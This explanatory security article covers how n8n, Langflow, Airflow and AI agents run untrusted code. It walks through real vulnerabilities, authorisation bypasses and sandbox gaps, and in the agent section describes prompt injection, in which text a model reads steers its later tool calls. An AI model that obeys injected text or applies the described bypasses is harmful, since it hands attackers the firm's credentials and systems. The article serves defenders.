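# Isolating untrusted code in automation platforms and agent tool use

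## Platforms that run code written by their users

A workflow automation platform carries out routine work between an organisation's other systems. When a customer fills in a web form, for example, the platform might look up the customer's record, change an address and send a message to the sales team. Employees set up these steps themselves, usually by drawing them as a diagram. Two such platforms are n8n, which organisations can run on their own servers, and Langflow, which people use to build applications around language models. Both let users add steps written in a programming language. AI agents also run untrusted code. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's instructions, which often include running a short script the model has just generated.

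When an automation platform runs its users' code, a machine that belongs to the organisation runs untrusted code, meaning code whose effects the operator cannot vouch for, though its writer may have meant no harm. The code is dangerous mostly because of where it runs. An automation platform is useful because it holds passwords and access keys for other systems, and the untrusted code often runs right beside them. The authority of running code is everything it can read, change or call. An isolation boundary is a mechanism meant to stop code on one side from using the authority on the other, whatever the code does. A sandbox is an environment with deliberately reduced authority in which untrusted code runs.

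Compass Security, a firm that tests clients' networks, assessed a self-hosted n8n instance in 2026 and put it in the same category as a jump host, the machine through which administrators reach protected servers. But the firm noted that organisations usually evaluate and deploy a self-hosted workflow engine like any other business application.

### What a running program can reach

An operating system runs each program as a process, with memory that other processes ordinarily cannot read. Every process has a user ID, a number that identifies an account on the machine, though not necessarily one that a person logs in to. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the disk, memory and network hardware. A process opens a file or a network connection by making a request to the kernel, known as a system call. If the request is for a file, the kernel first checks the process's user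 ID against the file's permissions.

An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a language such as JavaScript or Python. n8n is written in JavaScript, and its interpreter is Node.js. An interpreter runs code inside its own process, so a script's system calls carry the same user ID as the interpreter's own, and the kernel cannot distinguish them. If the same interpreter also runs the platform, the script starts with access to everything the platform has, including its files, memory, database connection and environment variables, unless something inside the interpreter withholds it. Environment variables are settings that the operator gives a process at start-up, and they often contain secrets.

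### From trigger to result

An n8n workflow might receive a customer's new address from a web form, tidy it, and write it into the customer database. The author draws these steps, called nodes, in a browser, and the n8n server saves the workflow.

The run begins when n8n receives the form's request at a web address. In a simple installation, the process that serves the editor also runs the workflow. This has been the default since version 1.0, and n8n cautions that a workflow that exhausts the memory might crash the entire application. Larger installations use the queue mode described in n8n's *Enable queue mode*. The main instance creates an execution without running it and passes the execution's ID to Redis, a separate program that keeps the queue. A worker, another n8n process, picks up the ID, loads the workflow from n8n's database and runs it. This split is meant to add capacity. It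 does little to isolate workflow authors from one another, because every worker needs the database and the key to the stored credentials, and by default one worker runs up to ten jobs at a time.

The first node needs the city from the submitted form, so the workflow's author has typed `{{$json.body.city}}` into one of its fields. This is an expression, a small piece of JavaScript-like code that, according to n8n's *Expressions versus data nodes*, can use data from earlier nodes, workflow metadata and environment variables. The author's browser evaluates it to show a preview during editing, and the n8n server evaluates it when the workflow runs. From version 2.35.0, the server does this by default in an isolate, a separate instance of the JavaScript engine with its own memory. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the earlier default engine had no isolation, so expressions ran in the same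 process as everything else. The browser still uses the unisolated engine unless the operator changes the setting. An expression there can reach the rest of the editor page, and a person who opens a colleague's workflow may well be running the colleague's expressions in their own session.

The next node is a Code node, where the workflow's author has written full JavaScript or Python to split the address into street and postcode. n8n sends the code and its input to a separate process called a task runner, which returns the result. By default, the runner is a child process of n8n and has the same user ID. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this arrangement "insecure by design". In this setup, code that escapes the runner's sandbox has the same access as n8n, including access to stored credentials.

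The last node needs a password for the customer database. n8n's *Set a custom encryption key* explains that n8n stores credentials in its own database, encrypted with a key that it generates at first launch and saves in a folder on the server, unless the operator supplies one through an environment variable. The process that runs the workflow reads the encrypted record, decrypts it with the key and holds the plain password in memory while it makes the call. This encryption helps against someone who has copied only the database, but not against code that has gained n8n's own access, since that code can fetch both the record and the key.

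n8n's *Rotate encryption keys* describes a newer scheme, on by default from version 3.0, in which a data key encrypts the credentials and the instance key protects the data key. Operators can now replace the data key at will. But every n8n process still holds the instance key, and n8n has no command to change it on an existing database. If the instance key leaks, the operator has to move to a new instance and then replace each stored password and access key at the service it belongs to.

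Once the password is decrypted, the n8n process connects to the customer database and logs in. The connection comes from n8n's place in the network and uses the account in the stored credential, so the database's logs will not normally show who wrote the workflow. Compass Security pointed out that this can undermine network segmentation, the practice of barring staff computers from opening administrative sessions on servers. n8n includes a node for SSH, the usual protocol for such sessions. If n8n can reach the servers, any user who can write a workflow can reach them too, without exploiting a software flaw. After the call, the worker writes the results to n8n's database and reports through Redis that the run has finished.

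### When a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a surrounding program gives it descriptions of tools, and the model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments in a format the program can parse. The program executes the call and adds the output to the model's input. The model then calls another tool or stops.

Suppose a customer asks an AI support agent why two invoices differ. The model calls a tool to fetch the invoices, and the program running the agent queries the database with its own credentials. The model then writes a Python script to compare the invoices. The program runs the script in a Python interpreter and returns the printed output to the model. The model often runs on its provider's machines and never touches the firm's files. Only the program and the processes it starts have direct access to the firm's systems. If the program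 starts the interpreter on its own machine under its own user ID, the script can reach much of what the program can.

An author fixes the steps of a workflow in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses the steps during the run. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out that tool output feeds back into the model's context, so data that any tool returns can influence which tool the model calls next. This allows prompt injection, in which text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can carry the injected text into later ones. The paper's threat model assumes the worst case, in which an attacker whose injection succeeds controls every later choice of tool and every argument. The paper reports no measurements, and this assumption is not an estimate of how often attacks work, but a design based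 on it does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

### Where the code comes from

Three kinds of author write code on these platforms, and they differ in who could have checked the code before it ran. A user who writes a Code node is an identifiable employee whose code a colleague can read. That gives some assurance as long as the employee is honest and nobody else is using the account.

A model may write code once or write new code on every run. n8n's cloud service had an AI Transform node that turned a short description into JavaScript and saved it in the workflow, where people could read it. Version 3.0, which is in early access, removes this node and provides a tool that moves the generated code into ordinary Code nodes, according to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*. After the move, readers can't tell from the node type that a model wrote the code. The support agent's script is harder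 to vouch for, because it is generated seconds before it runs and depends on what the customer wrote. Langflow's *Security* acknowledges that people who build flows can run any Python with full access to the server process, its files and its network, and that some components run code a model generates from user input, all without isolation between users.

Third parties contribute code through community packages and shared templates. A community package adds nodes to n8n, which loads the package alongside its own code. Version 3.0 will by default refuse packages that n8n has not verified and stop loading those already installed. A shared template is someone else's workflow. Its expressions and Code nodes run in the importing user's workflow as if that user had written them, though the user may have read only the diagram.

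These differences matter to anyone who reviews the code or is accountable for it, but they don't affect the kernel's check on a system call, which is based on the process's user ID.

### How flaws get numbers and scores

Remote code execution means that an attacker runs code of their choice on a machine over the network. On a platform where users are supposed to run code, the flaw lies in how much authority that code gets. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68613* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a flaw in n8n. Users were allowed to write expressions, but under certain conditions a logged-in user could write one that ran arbitrary code with the privileges of the n8n process, which n8n had meant to withhold.

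The label on that flaw is a CVE number, a unique identifier that the CVE Program assigns so that people can be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. A CVSS score grades a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the expression flaw at 9.9. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) cautions in its *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NVD's own assessments cover only a flaw's innate characteristics, so the score is the same for a test server with invented data and a server that holds payroll passwords. When a vendor publishes no details, NVD assumes the worst case and assigns 10.0, so missing information can also raise a score.

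In March 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the expression flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The listing also appears in NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*.

Whether a behaviour gets a CVE number depends partly on what the vendor promised. NVD's *CVE-2025-68697 Detail* covers n8n installations before version 2.0.0 that ran Code nodes without task runners. Workflow authors on those installations could call n8n's internal helper functions and act on the server with n8n's privileges. Langflow documents similar access as intended behaviour. CVE counts are therefore a poor guide to which platform gives workflow authors more control over the server.

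### An example firm

A hypothetical firm has 200 staff and one automation platform on its own server. Forty employees write workflows, and three administrators manage the platform. Compass Security found that n8n by default gives each new user a role that can create and run workflows, so a firm that connects the platform to its staff directory can end up with many more than forty authors. This firm's platform stores credentials for the payroll system, the customer records and the firm's cloud account. The firm also has an AI support agent that answers customers and runs Python that its model generates.

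Suppose an attacker obtains the password of one of the forty authors, perhaps through a fake login page. If the platform requires only a password, the attacker can log in as that author, then write and run an expression or a Code node. The platform is designed to let authors do this. Even if the author never had permission to use the payroll credential, the attacker's code may run in a process that can decrypt it, or in one with the same user ID as such a process. Then only the isolation between the code and that process's authority protects the payroll system. The support agent is exposed in another way, because anyone who can send the firm a message can put text in front of the model without a password.

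## Logging in and being allowed to run code

Authentication is meant to establish who is making a request, but the platform can only match the request to an account. When the attacker at the example firm types in the stolen password, they therefore get the same result as the real author. Authorisation then determines what that account may do, including whether it may run code. Isolation determines what the code can reach once it runs.

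Langflow is a good case for treating these questions separately, because its developers addressed them one at a time between early 2025 and late 2026. They closed gaps in login first, restricted the right to run code much later, and still leave most of the isolation to the operator.

### Why roles do not bind people who can run code

Many platforms sort accounts into roles. Langflow has regular users and superusers, and only superusers can manage other people's accounts. Such roles look like a limit on what a regular user can do, but a short argument suggests that they fail against anyone who can run code:

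1. Code has the authority of the process that runs it.
2. The process that runs users' code is the platform's server process, which can read the user database and the keys.
3. A role consists of an entry in that database and a check that the server makes before it acts.
4. So a role cannot bind anyone who may run code in the server process. That person's code can change the entry, or do the job directly without going through the check.

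The first premise holds by default, with two exceptions. The interpreter can withhold something from the script, or the platform can start the script in another process with less authority. In Langflow, users write Python for components, which are the steps of a workflow. That code runs inside the server process, and neither exception applies to it.

The server process also holds the keys, because it has to recognise logged-in users and decrypt stored credentials to use them. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, a single secret key encrypts sensitive data such as stored API keys. Under one of the signing methods, the same key also signs session tokens, the strings that a browser sends to show that its user has logged in. Code that reads this key can decrypt the credentials and, with that signing method, forge a token for any account. An operator who turns on the login must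 also give the server a superuser password as an environment variable. Sunkavally (2025), who works at Horizon3, a firm that sells automated security testing, showed in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that code running on such a server could read the superuser's name and password from its environment variables.

An operator can make the server process hold much less by starting a separate server for each customer, with a database account that sees only that customer's records. Code running there then has nobody else's data to read. Checks outside the platform also help, because changing a role in Langflow has no effect on permissions that a database enforces itself. Langflow tells anyone who offers it as a service to third parties to enforce authentication and authorisation outside the Langflow container. The argument therefore applies to roles that the platform keeps and checks by itself, as is usual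 when a firm installs the software on one server.

Roles still stop colleagues from editing each other's work by accident and keep long lists of workflows manageable. They also help with audits. Version 1.13 of Langflow added an optional log that records who attempted a change to a workflow, when, and what they wrote. If a workflow breaks, the log will show which colleague changed it. But it is poor evidence against a colleague who meant harm, because the server writes the log, and code with the server's authority can make false entries or act in someone else's name.

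The argument also does not cover people who cannot run code. An employee who is allowed to start a workflow but not change it has to go through the server's checks, so the role does limit what that employee can do. A platform can therefore make its roles somewhat effective by removing the right to write code from most accounts, as Langflow eventually did.

### An endpoint that ran code without a login

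Sunkavally considered remote code execution to be a feature that Langflow offers every logged-in user, and therefore found four earlier Langflow vulnerability reports questionable. They seemed to apply only if the operator had turned the login off or the attacker already had an account. Sunkavally wanted to know what an attacker without an account could do when the login was on.

Langflow had an endpoint (a web address at which a server accepts one kind of request) that checked Python code for errors without requiring a login. It loaded the code's imports and executed its function definitions. Executing a definition does not normally run the function, but Python immediately evaluates some expressions attached to the definition, so the check ran part of the code it was supposed to inspect. The design error was treating the check as harmless even though it executed code.

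This flaw is CVE-2025-3248. Sunkavally's tests suggested that most, perhaps all, Langflow releases before 1.3.0 were exploitable. Censys, which catalogues machines on the internet, listed more than 500 exposed Langflow servers at the time.

Version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, required users to log in before calling the endpoint. A regular user could still use the endpoint to run code and become a superuser, but Sunkavally noted that regular users could already do that without it. The fix restricted who could call the endpoint without changing who could run code or what the code could reach. Sunkavally ends the post by asking why Langflow distinguishes between superusers and regular users when every regular user can execute code on the server by design.

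Langflow's security documentation describes its access controls as "designed for usability, not security enforcement" and says that users can reach the underlying database connections directly. This is roughly the argument made above, and the vendor accepts its conclusion. An operator who hasn't read the documentation and sees only a screen with two kinds of account will probably assume that the difference between them provides some protection.

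The missing login was still a serious flaw because it let in strangers nobody had meant to trust. *Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) explains that an automated security scanner that flags every place where Langflow evaluates code will produce mostly false alarms, since evaluating logged-in users' code is the product's main function. A useful scanner has to trace whether a caller without an account can reach one of those places.

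Requiring a login also helps only as much as the login keeps people out. Before version 1.13, Langflow by default signed every visitor in automatically as the superuser. *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-7873)*, from the security company AhnLab, describes under CVE-2026-9198 how automatic login combined with the code-checking feature again allowed remote code execution in versions up to 1.10.0. On a server with the default settings, automatic login therefore let people past the login that the 2025 fix had put in front of the endpoint.

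Turning off automatic login did not always protect Langflow. *H3-2026-0055*, a Horizon3 advisory, reports that versions up to 1.10.1 created a superuser account with a fixed name and password. Langflow was supposed to remove the account when the operator turned off automatic login, but did not if anyone had already used the account. An attacker could then look up the password and log in as a superuser. Langflow has since stopped creating or accepting those credentials.

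### From regular user to superuser

In August 2025, NVD (2025) published CVE-2025-57760, a flaw in Langflow that let a regular user who could run code on the server become a superuser. Researchers at the security company Check Point found the flaw. Langflow's container included a command-line program for administrators, and one of its commands created a superuser without checking whether one already existed. A regular user's code could run that command because the code ran in the same container as the server. The user could then log in to the new account through the normal page.

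The new account gave the attacker access to every user's data and workflows and to the stored credentials, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1526* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The attacker could also delete other users or reset their passwords. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

The attacker already had most of this access before running the command, since the server process could read the same data. The new account mainly made the access easier to use and longer-lasting. An attacker with the account can return later and browse the stored workflows in the editor, even if the operator has since closed the route the original code used.

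The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.5.1 of langflow-base, the package that contains Langflow's core. They also added a setting that disables the command, and they recommend using it, but the command is still enabled by default. Both measures affect only that command, so a user whose code has the server's database connection could still change the entry that records who is a superuser. CVE-2025-57760 therefore shows that the premises hold on a real system, though the fix removed the easiest way to demonstrate this.

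### A route that was public on purpose

Langflow lets the owner of a workflow publish it so that anyone with the link can run it without an account. A firm might publish a chatbot this way. The endpoint behind this feature therefore cannot require a login.

CVE-2026-33017 is a vulnerability in a Langflow endpoint that was meant to let unauthenticated users run a workflow its owner had saved. According to GCVE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), the endpoint also accepted an optional field containing a complete workflow definition. If a caller filled in that field, Langflow used the caller's definition instead of the saved one and executed any Python in it without a sandbox.

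This flaw has the same result as CVE-2025-3248 but a different cause. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), which contains the full advisory, compares the two and concludes that a login could not fix this one. The endpoint had to stop accepting code from the caller. The mistake was in authorisation, because Langflow correctly allowed anyone to start a particular workflow but accidentally also allowed them to decide what was in it. GCVE's record nevertheless labels the flaw "missing authentication" as well as code injection. A developer who relied only on the "missing authentication" label might add a login and break the feature, or leave the endpoint unchanged because it was meant to be public.

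An attacker needed the identifier of a published workflow, which is in the shared link. If automatic login was on, the attacker could get superuser access and publish a workflow themselves, so operators who had never published one were also exposed.

*CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the security company Sysdig, describes how quickly attackers used the flaw. Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig set up honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable servers meant to attract attackers. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and the first attack arrived about 20 hours later, at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig found no public exploit code at that point and thinks the attackers worked from the advisory, which named the endpoint and explained the mechanism.

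The early requests only tested whether code would run. Nearly 25 hours after the advisory, one attacker copied a server's environment variables, then searched for configuration files and read the secrets in them. This supports the premise that the server process can read the keys. The process on the honeypot ran under an ordinary account named "langflow". Its lack of administrator rights did not protect the secrets, because an attacker needs only the platform's own permissions to read the platform's credentials.

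Sysdig's data is better evidence of how quickly the attacks began than of how widespread they were. The company recorded attacks from six addresses in 48 hours, and it suspects that one operator controlled four and another controlled two. It sells software that detects this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the conclusion that patching is too slow. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) raised the possibility that the visitors were researchers, but Sysdig replied that their attempts to download more malware made this unlikely. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March.

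Sources disagree about which version fixed the vulnerability. GCVE lists 1.9.0 as the fix, but 1.8.2 is already safe according to the NVD version range in the same record. OSV lists 1.8.2 as vulnerable. An operator who relied on NVD's range might have stopped upgrading too early.

OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) reports another flaw in the same endpoint that let a stranger running a published workflow supply Python for its individual components. The affected versions include 1.9.0, which was supposed to fix the earlier flaw. The developers fixed this one in 1.9.2. For published workflows, Langflow now ignores component code from both the saved workflow and the caller, and runs the server's own copy of each component. If the server has no copy of a component, the workflow does not run.

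This rule covered only the paths where the developers had applied it. In August 2026, IBM, which backs the project, published *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities*. One of the flaws was in a separate feature that lets other agents call a Langflow workflow. If an operator had enabled the feature and published an agent without requiring a login, requests bypassed the check that protected other public endpoints, and a stranger could again run Python on the server. Version 1.11.2 fixed the flaw.

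### Reserving code for administrators

Langflow has two settings that limit who can supply code. One blocks custom components for everybody, including superusers, so the server runs only components the operator has installed. The other lets only superusers write component code. Both settings were optional for a long time, and Langflow's *Block custom components*, in the edition for the release current in late November 2026, still describes them as optional. It states that any active regular user can run code on the server unless the operator uses one of the settings, and it calls this expected behaviour. A server with several users and no restriction prints a warning at start-up.

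The edition of Langflow's *Block custom components* for the coming version lists 1.13.2 as the first release that reserves component code for superusers by default. Version 1.13, which Langflow says came out on 22 October 2026, made login the default in the official packages but did not change who could write code. From 1.13.2, the restriction also applies to existing installations when they upgrade, so operators get the safer behaviour without changing any settings.

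Regular users can still build workflows from the server's own components, except those for running code, such as the Python Interpreter. If a saved workflow contains custom code, an administrator has to review the code and install it on the server before regular users can run the workflow. This adds to administrators' work, especially at firms with many workflow authors.

An operator can turn the restriction off, which again lets regular users run code with the server process's full permissions. This is equivalent to giving each of them the platform's credentials. Langflow offers the option for trusted deployments in which every user may execute Python on the server, but an attacker who has a user's password can then run code there too.

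Roles still don't limit people who can run code, but the new default makes that group much smaller. A regular user who can't supply code has to go through the server's checks, so the distinction that puzzled Sunkavally now limits what that user can do. This works only if the restriction covers every path by which a user's text can reach the interpreter.

### Paths that the restrictions missed

IBM's *Policies Component Dynamic CodeInput Fields Bypass Custom Component Validation*, a bulletin from July 2026, describes how a regular user could run code on a Langflow server even when the operator had blocked custom components. Langflow enforced the block by comparing the code in each component's main code field with the code it allowed. But the Policies component, which puts guards around the tools that an agent can call, stored generated Python in additional fields that Langflow did not check.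 A user could put code in one of these fields and save the workflow, and the server would run the code when an agent called the guarded tool.

An attacker could also use the flaw, CVE-2026-9135, against other users. Another Langflow tool for updating component fields accepted a user ID from the caller, so an attacker could supply someone else's ID and insert code into that person's workflow. IBM scored the flaw at 9.9. Version 1.10.1 extended the check to all fields that can contain executable code.

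Other flaws also involved a check in one place and execution in another. In IBM's *Flow Validation Bypass via Empty Component Type Field* (2026), the check skipped any component without a stated type, and the server then built it anyway. Such a check fails open, meaning it allows whatever it cannot classify. The fix was to block these components. The August bulletin on the agent feature also described a code-running component that lacked the check similar components had, and a field for data type names that let its contents reach Python's evaluator. The second flaw is hard to anticipate because nobody designed that field to hold code.

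These flaws concerned the setting that blocks custom code for everybody, but the setting that reserves it for superusers also had a gap. According to IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* (2026), the endpoint for creating components refused regular users, but the endpoint for building a workflow accepted component code in the request without checking the setting or the user's role. A regular user who owned a workflow could therefore submit code there and run it with the server's privileges. Langflow 1.11.3 fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-19298, at the end of August.

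Bulletins from about two months therefore describe five ways around the two settings. They do not report attacks that used these bypasses, and the number may partly reflect how closely people were examining Langflow that summer. All five fixes came before the restriction became the default, so 1.13.2 starts from a better position than the optional setting did. Still, these bypasses give a reasonable idea of how difficult the task is. Langflow executes code in many places, and each new feature can add another. A developer who checks code at the entry points has to find all of them, whereas checking it where it reaches the interpreter leaves fewer places to cover.

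Langflow's rule of running only its own copy of a component is more reliable for a related reason. The server doesn't run the code in a request, so it no longer has to judge whether that code is acceptable. Text can still reach the evaluator by a route the rule doesn't cover, as it did through the data-type field. Langflow labels the setting that blocks custom components a beta feature and warns operators not to rely on it as their only safeguard.

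### What happens when a check fails

If a permission check misses a way to run code, only isolation limits the damage. Langflow has an optional sandbox, but it covers only the Python Interpreter component and its older equivalent, which run code received as input during a workflow. The server compiles and executes custom component code earlier, outside the sandbox, when it builds the workflow. If everyone can write components, the sandbox therefore isolates only a small part of the code that users can supply. Langflow warns that the sandbox does not replace restrictions on who may write components.

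The table shows how Langflow's protections for custom component code changed. It describes the official packages with default settings unless a cell lists another setting.

| Langflow version | Login required | Permission to run code required | Isolation from the server process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.3.0 | No: the code-checking endpoint was open even with the login turned on | No | None |
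| 1.3.0 to 1.9.1 | Only if the operator turned off automatic login, and never for published workflows, which accepted callers' code | No | None |
| 1.9.2 to 1.12 | Only if the operator turned off automatic login | Only if the operator turned on a restriction, with known gaps until 1.11.3 | None |
| 1.13, before 1.13.2 | Yes | Only if the operator turns on a restriction | None |
| From 1.13.2 | Yes | Yes: superusers only | None |

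The last column is the same in every row because Langflow leaves this part to the operator. For customers who must not see each other's data, Langflow recommends separate processes, storage and database access, along with network limits.

If the example firm ran version 1.13.2 with its defaults, an attacker who stole an ordinary author's password could no longer write new component code, provided that the restriction has no further gaps. An attacker who stole the password of one of the three administrators could still take over the whole server. The administrators would also have to review the custom components that forty colleagues want to use, and every component they approved would run in the process that can decrypt the payroll credential.

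## When the attacker has a valid account

A login keeps strangers out, but it doesn't stop an attacker who already has an account, or hostile code that an honest user brings in from outside. The attacker with an account and whoever wrote the hostile code know and want different things, and a defence that works well against one may be useless against the other.

### Four adversaries who get past the login

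A malicious employee already has an account and knows which workflows touch payroll and who is likely to notice a change. They may want salary records, or a workflow that keeps running after they leave. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, does not stop them because they have the phone. Alerts about unfamiliar devices miss them too. Review by a colleague is more promising. n8n has optional workflow reviews, which block an author from publishing a workflow while a review is open. This helps less if the author can run the unpublished draft as a test. An administrator can also switch the feature off, which lifts the block on workflows still under review.

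An outsider with a stolen account has the same permissions as its owner but knows much less about the firm. They probably want the stored credentials, since these open other systems and keep working after the firm has closed the account. A second factor and device alerts help against this attacker, but vetting staff does not, and the audit log will show the innocent owner's name. n8n's warning about its Execute Command node, which runs operating-system commands on the server, covers both this attacker and the malicious employee. According to Docker Scout's copy of the warning, *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8*, either could use the node to take over the whole system.

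An attacker who publishes a hostile template or package doesn't need an account. They wait for an honest user to import it into a workflow. They can't choose who that will be, so they probably want whatever credentials they find. The import comes from a real employee with the right password on the usual laptop, so every identity check passes. Reading the code before importing it can help, and so can letting only administrators install packages.

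Against this adversary, "requires authentication" is also less reassuring than it sounds. GitLab's *GHSA-rcv6-pvrj-4xcg* (2026) describes a flaw in n8n's node for Git, a program that tracks versions of files. A user allowed to create and run workflows could prepare a set of files that made Git run commands on the n8n host. The attacker in the advisory has an account, but the attack consists of workflow steps, so someone without an account could presumably put them in a template for an account holder to import and run.

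A tenant is a customer or user group whose data and code the platform must keep separate from other tenants'. A hostile tenant has a legitimate account and permission to run code in their own area, and wants to reach someone else's. On a service open to the public, anyone who signs up could be hostile, and the operator can't vet or dismiss them as it could an employee. Langflow tells operators who serve third parties to assume that any code it executes might be malicious.

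Small permission errors matter more between tenants than between colleagues. OSV's *CVE-2026-56778* describes an n8n flaw that let a user with read-only access to a shared workflow rerun its past executions. If the workflow pays a supplier, that user might repeat the payment.

### What Compass Security found in n8n

Compass Security's assessment from July 2026 describes what an ordinary n8n account can do without exploiting a software flaw. A client had asked the firm to test its internal network, which included n8n, and the assessor had never used the platform before. The findings concern a self-hosted installation of version 2.0 with default settings.

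Compass Security credits version 2.0 with running the Code node in a task runner and, by default, preventing its code from reading environment variables. These protections cover only the Code node, so other nodes can still work with files or contact other machines directly.

The clearest example is the SSH node, which lets authors bypass network segmentation. Compass Security points out that an author's session through this node may not trigger the alerts that a direct connection would. The same applies to nodes that query databases or internal web services.

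The number of people who can do this depends on the default role, called Member, and on the connection to the staff directory. That connection can use LDAP, a protocol for looking up accounts. An administrator sets which part of the directory n8n searches and which users it accepts. If these settings are broad, the example firm could have two hundred accounts worth stealing instead of forty, and many of their owners would never have opened n8n.

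Administrators can also undo a safe default by accident. Version 2.0 disables the Execute Command node and the Local File Trigger node, which starts a workflow when a file changes, by putting them on a list of excluded nodes. An administrator can set this list through an environment variable, but the new list replaces the default one instead of adding to it. Suppose the example firm tries to make its server safer by hiding some database nodes that nobody uses, and enters only those. The database nodes disappear from the editor, but the two dangerous nodes become available again, even though nothing the administrator typed mentions running commands. An empty list enables every node.

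Compass Security found no way to restrict n8n's nodes by role, for example by allowing only the infrastructure team to use the SSH node. n8n's roles control access to things such as projects, workflows and credentials, but the list of available nodes and the limits on which directories file-handling nodes may use apply to the whole instance. A firm could run a second instance for the infrastructure team, but it would then have to maintain both.

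n8n has since added more flexible roles. n8n's *Create custom instance roles* gives their release date as 7 July 2026 and limits them to the Enterprise plan. The examples that n8n gives are managing users, tags and API keys, which are administrative tasks rather than types of node. In n8n's community forum, a feature request titled *Enable enterprise control over node usage with governance policies* asks for rules that would allow or block nodes for each project, so Compass Security is not alone in noticing the gap.

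Compass Security's advice to treat n8n like a jump host seems right for the default installation. Following it would mean giving accounts only to people the firm would trust with access to its servers. That is hard to reconcile with the reason many firms buy n8n, which is to let ordinary staff automate their own work.

### Whether code execution by an author is a flaw

When an author can run any command on the server, some vendors issue a critical advisory and others reply that the product is working as intended. These vendors differ mostly in how much they expect operators to trust their authors.

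n8n usually takes the view that authors should not control the server. It treated the expression flaw CVE-2025-68613 as critical. A month later, the security company JFrog disclosed another flaw in the same feature. GCVE's *CVE-2026-1470* (2026) lists it at 9.9 and says that it let a logged-in user run code with the privileges of the n8n process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* notes that an attacker needed the right to create or change workflows, which firms often give to legitimate users.

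This position assumes that the sandbox will contain even a hostile author's code. That assumption fails when the sandbox has a vulnerability or a node runs outside it. According to GCVE, n8n's interim advice for CVE-2025-68613 was to let only fully trusted users edit workflows. So until an operator installs the fix, n8n also relies on trusting workflow authors.

n8n's Execute Command node is a risk when accounts that the operator does not fully trust can use it, because the node is designed to run commands, as n8n's advisory says. Wiz's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* dates the advisory to October 2025 and gives the issue a score of 8.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71380* (2026), which followed in July 2026, classes it as improper access control. By then, n8n had disabled the node by default, which addresses the problem better than a patch could, because there was no faulty line of code to correct.

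Langflow long took the opposite view and called code execution by any logged-in user expected behaviour. This assumes that everyone with an account can be trusted as much as the person who runs the server. That might be true of a small team on one machine, but it stops being true once the firm has many users or somebody steals a password. The two restrictions on custom code changed what counts as a flaw. IBM scored CVE-2026-19298, which bypasses the superuser-only setting, at 8.8, although a regular user running the same code without that setting would have been normal use.

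Apache Airflow, an open-source platform for scheduled data processing, is more explicit about which users are trusted. Its workflows are Python files called Dags. The *Airflow Security Model* distinguishes the people who install and configure the system, the people who write Dags, and the people who use the web interface. Dag authors may run any code in the workers that carry out tasks, the component that reads Dag files, and the component that waits for outside events. Airflow does not check or sandbox this code, and the document describes doing so as "very difficult if not impossible". A report that a Dag author can run code there, or get at credentials that way, therefore does not count as a vulnerability.

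Airflow still recognises vulnerabilities that involve its authors. They should never be able to run arbitrary code inside the scheduler, which decides when tasks start, or inside the server behind the web interface. *Apache Airflow has DAG Author Code Execution possibility in airflow-scheduler*, an entry in the security company Corgea's database, describes a 2024 flaw that let authors run code in the scheduler through a field meant for documentation. Airflow fixed it because its security model forbids this. An injection flaw also counts as a vulnerability if someone who only uses the web interface can trigger it without relying on unsafe code written by an author.

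Under Airflow's model, users who only configure connections to outside systems also need a high degree of trust, because certain connection settings can cause code to run on a worker. An operator could easily overlook this group because the job sounds clerical.

Apache Airflow assumes that Dag authors are honest, and the project is open about what can happen when one isn't. Airflow has guards that stop a Dag author's code from opening the platform's database by accident. A malicious author can get around them because the code that reads Dag files runs under the same user ID as a parent process that holds the database password. With that password, the author can change any workflow or stored connection. The workers are better separated because an operator can leave the database password off them.

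Airflow has an experimental feature for sharing one installation among several teams, but the feature does not guarantee isolation between their running tasks. Operators should assume that any Dag author can change any team's Dags. Two groups that must not see each other's data therefore need more separation than Airflow provides by itself. The Airflow project suggests several measures, including dedicated infrastructure for each team.

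Storing Airflow Dags as files helps against a dishonest author, because a firm can require a second person to approve each change before Airflow loads it. An attacker with one stolen account would then have to get the code past a reviewer. The Airflow project suggests this review but leaves it to the operator. A hostile package might still get through, because reviewers rarely read all the code that a Dag imports.

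Airflow's position is the easiest of these for an operator to act on because it specifies who must be trusted and which processes they can affect. n8n's is better for firms that want ordinary staff to write workflows, but only while its sandbox works. Whether a vendor calls code execution a feature or a vulnerability mainly determines whether it will issue a patch. Either way, an attacker who steals a trusted author's password can reach everything that author's code can.

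### How a severity score treats the login

Under CVSS 3.1, the version most of these advisories use, how much an account requirement lowers a flaw's score depends on a property called scope.

Scope concerns what controls the resources that an attack affects. An operating system controls which processes may open which files, and an application or a sandbox can similarly control access to its own resources. The scope is unchanged if an attack affects only resources under the same control as the flawed component, and changed if it reaches resources that something else controls. A typical example of the latter is code that escapes from a sandbox into the surrounding machine.

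The table gives the scores for an attack over the network that is easy to carry out, needs no action by another user, and gives the attacker full control over data and availability.

| | No account needed | Ordinary account needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Scope changed | 10.0 | 9.9 |

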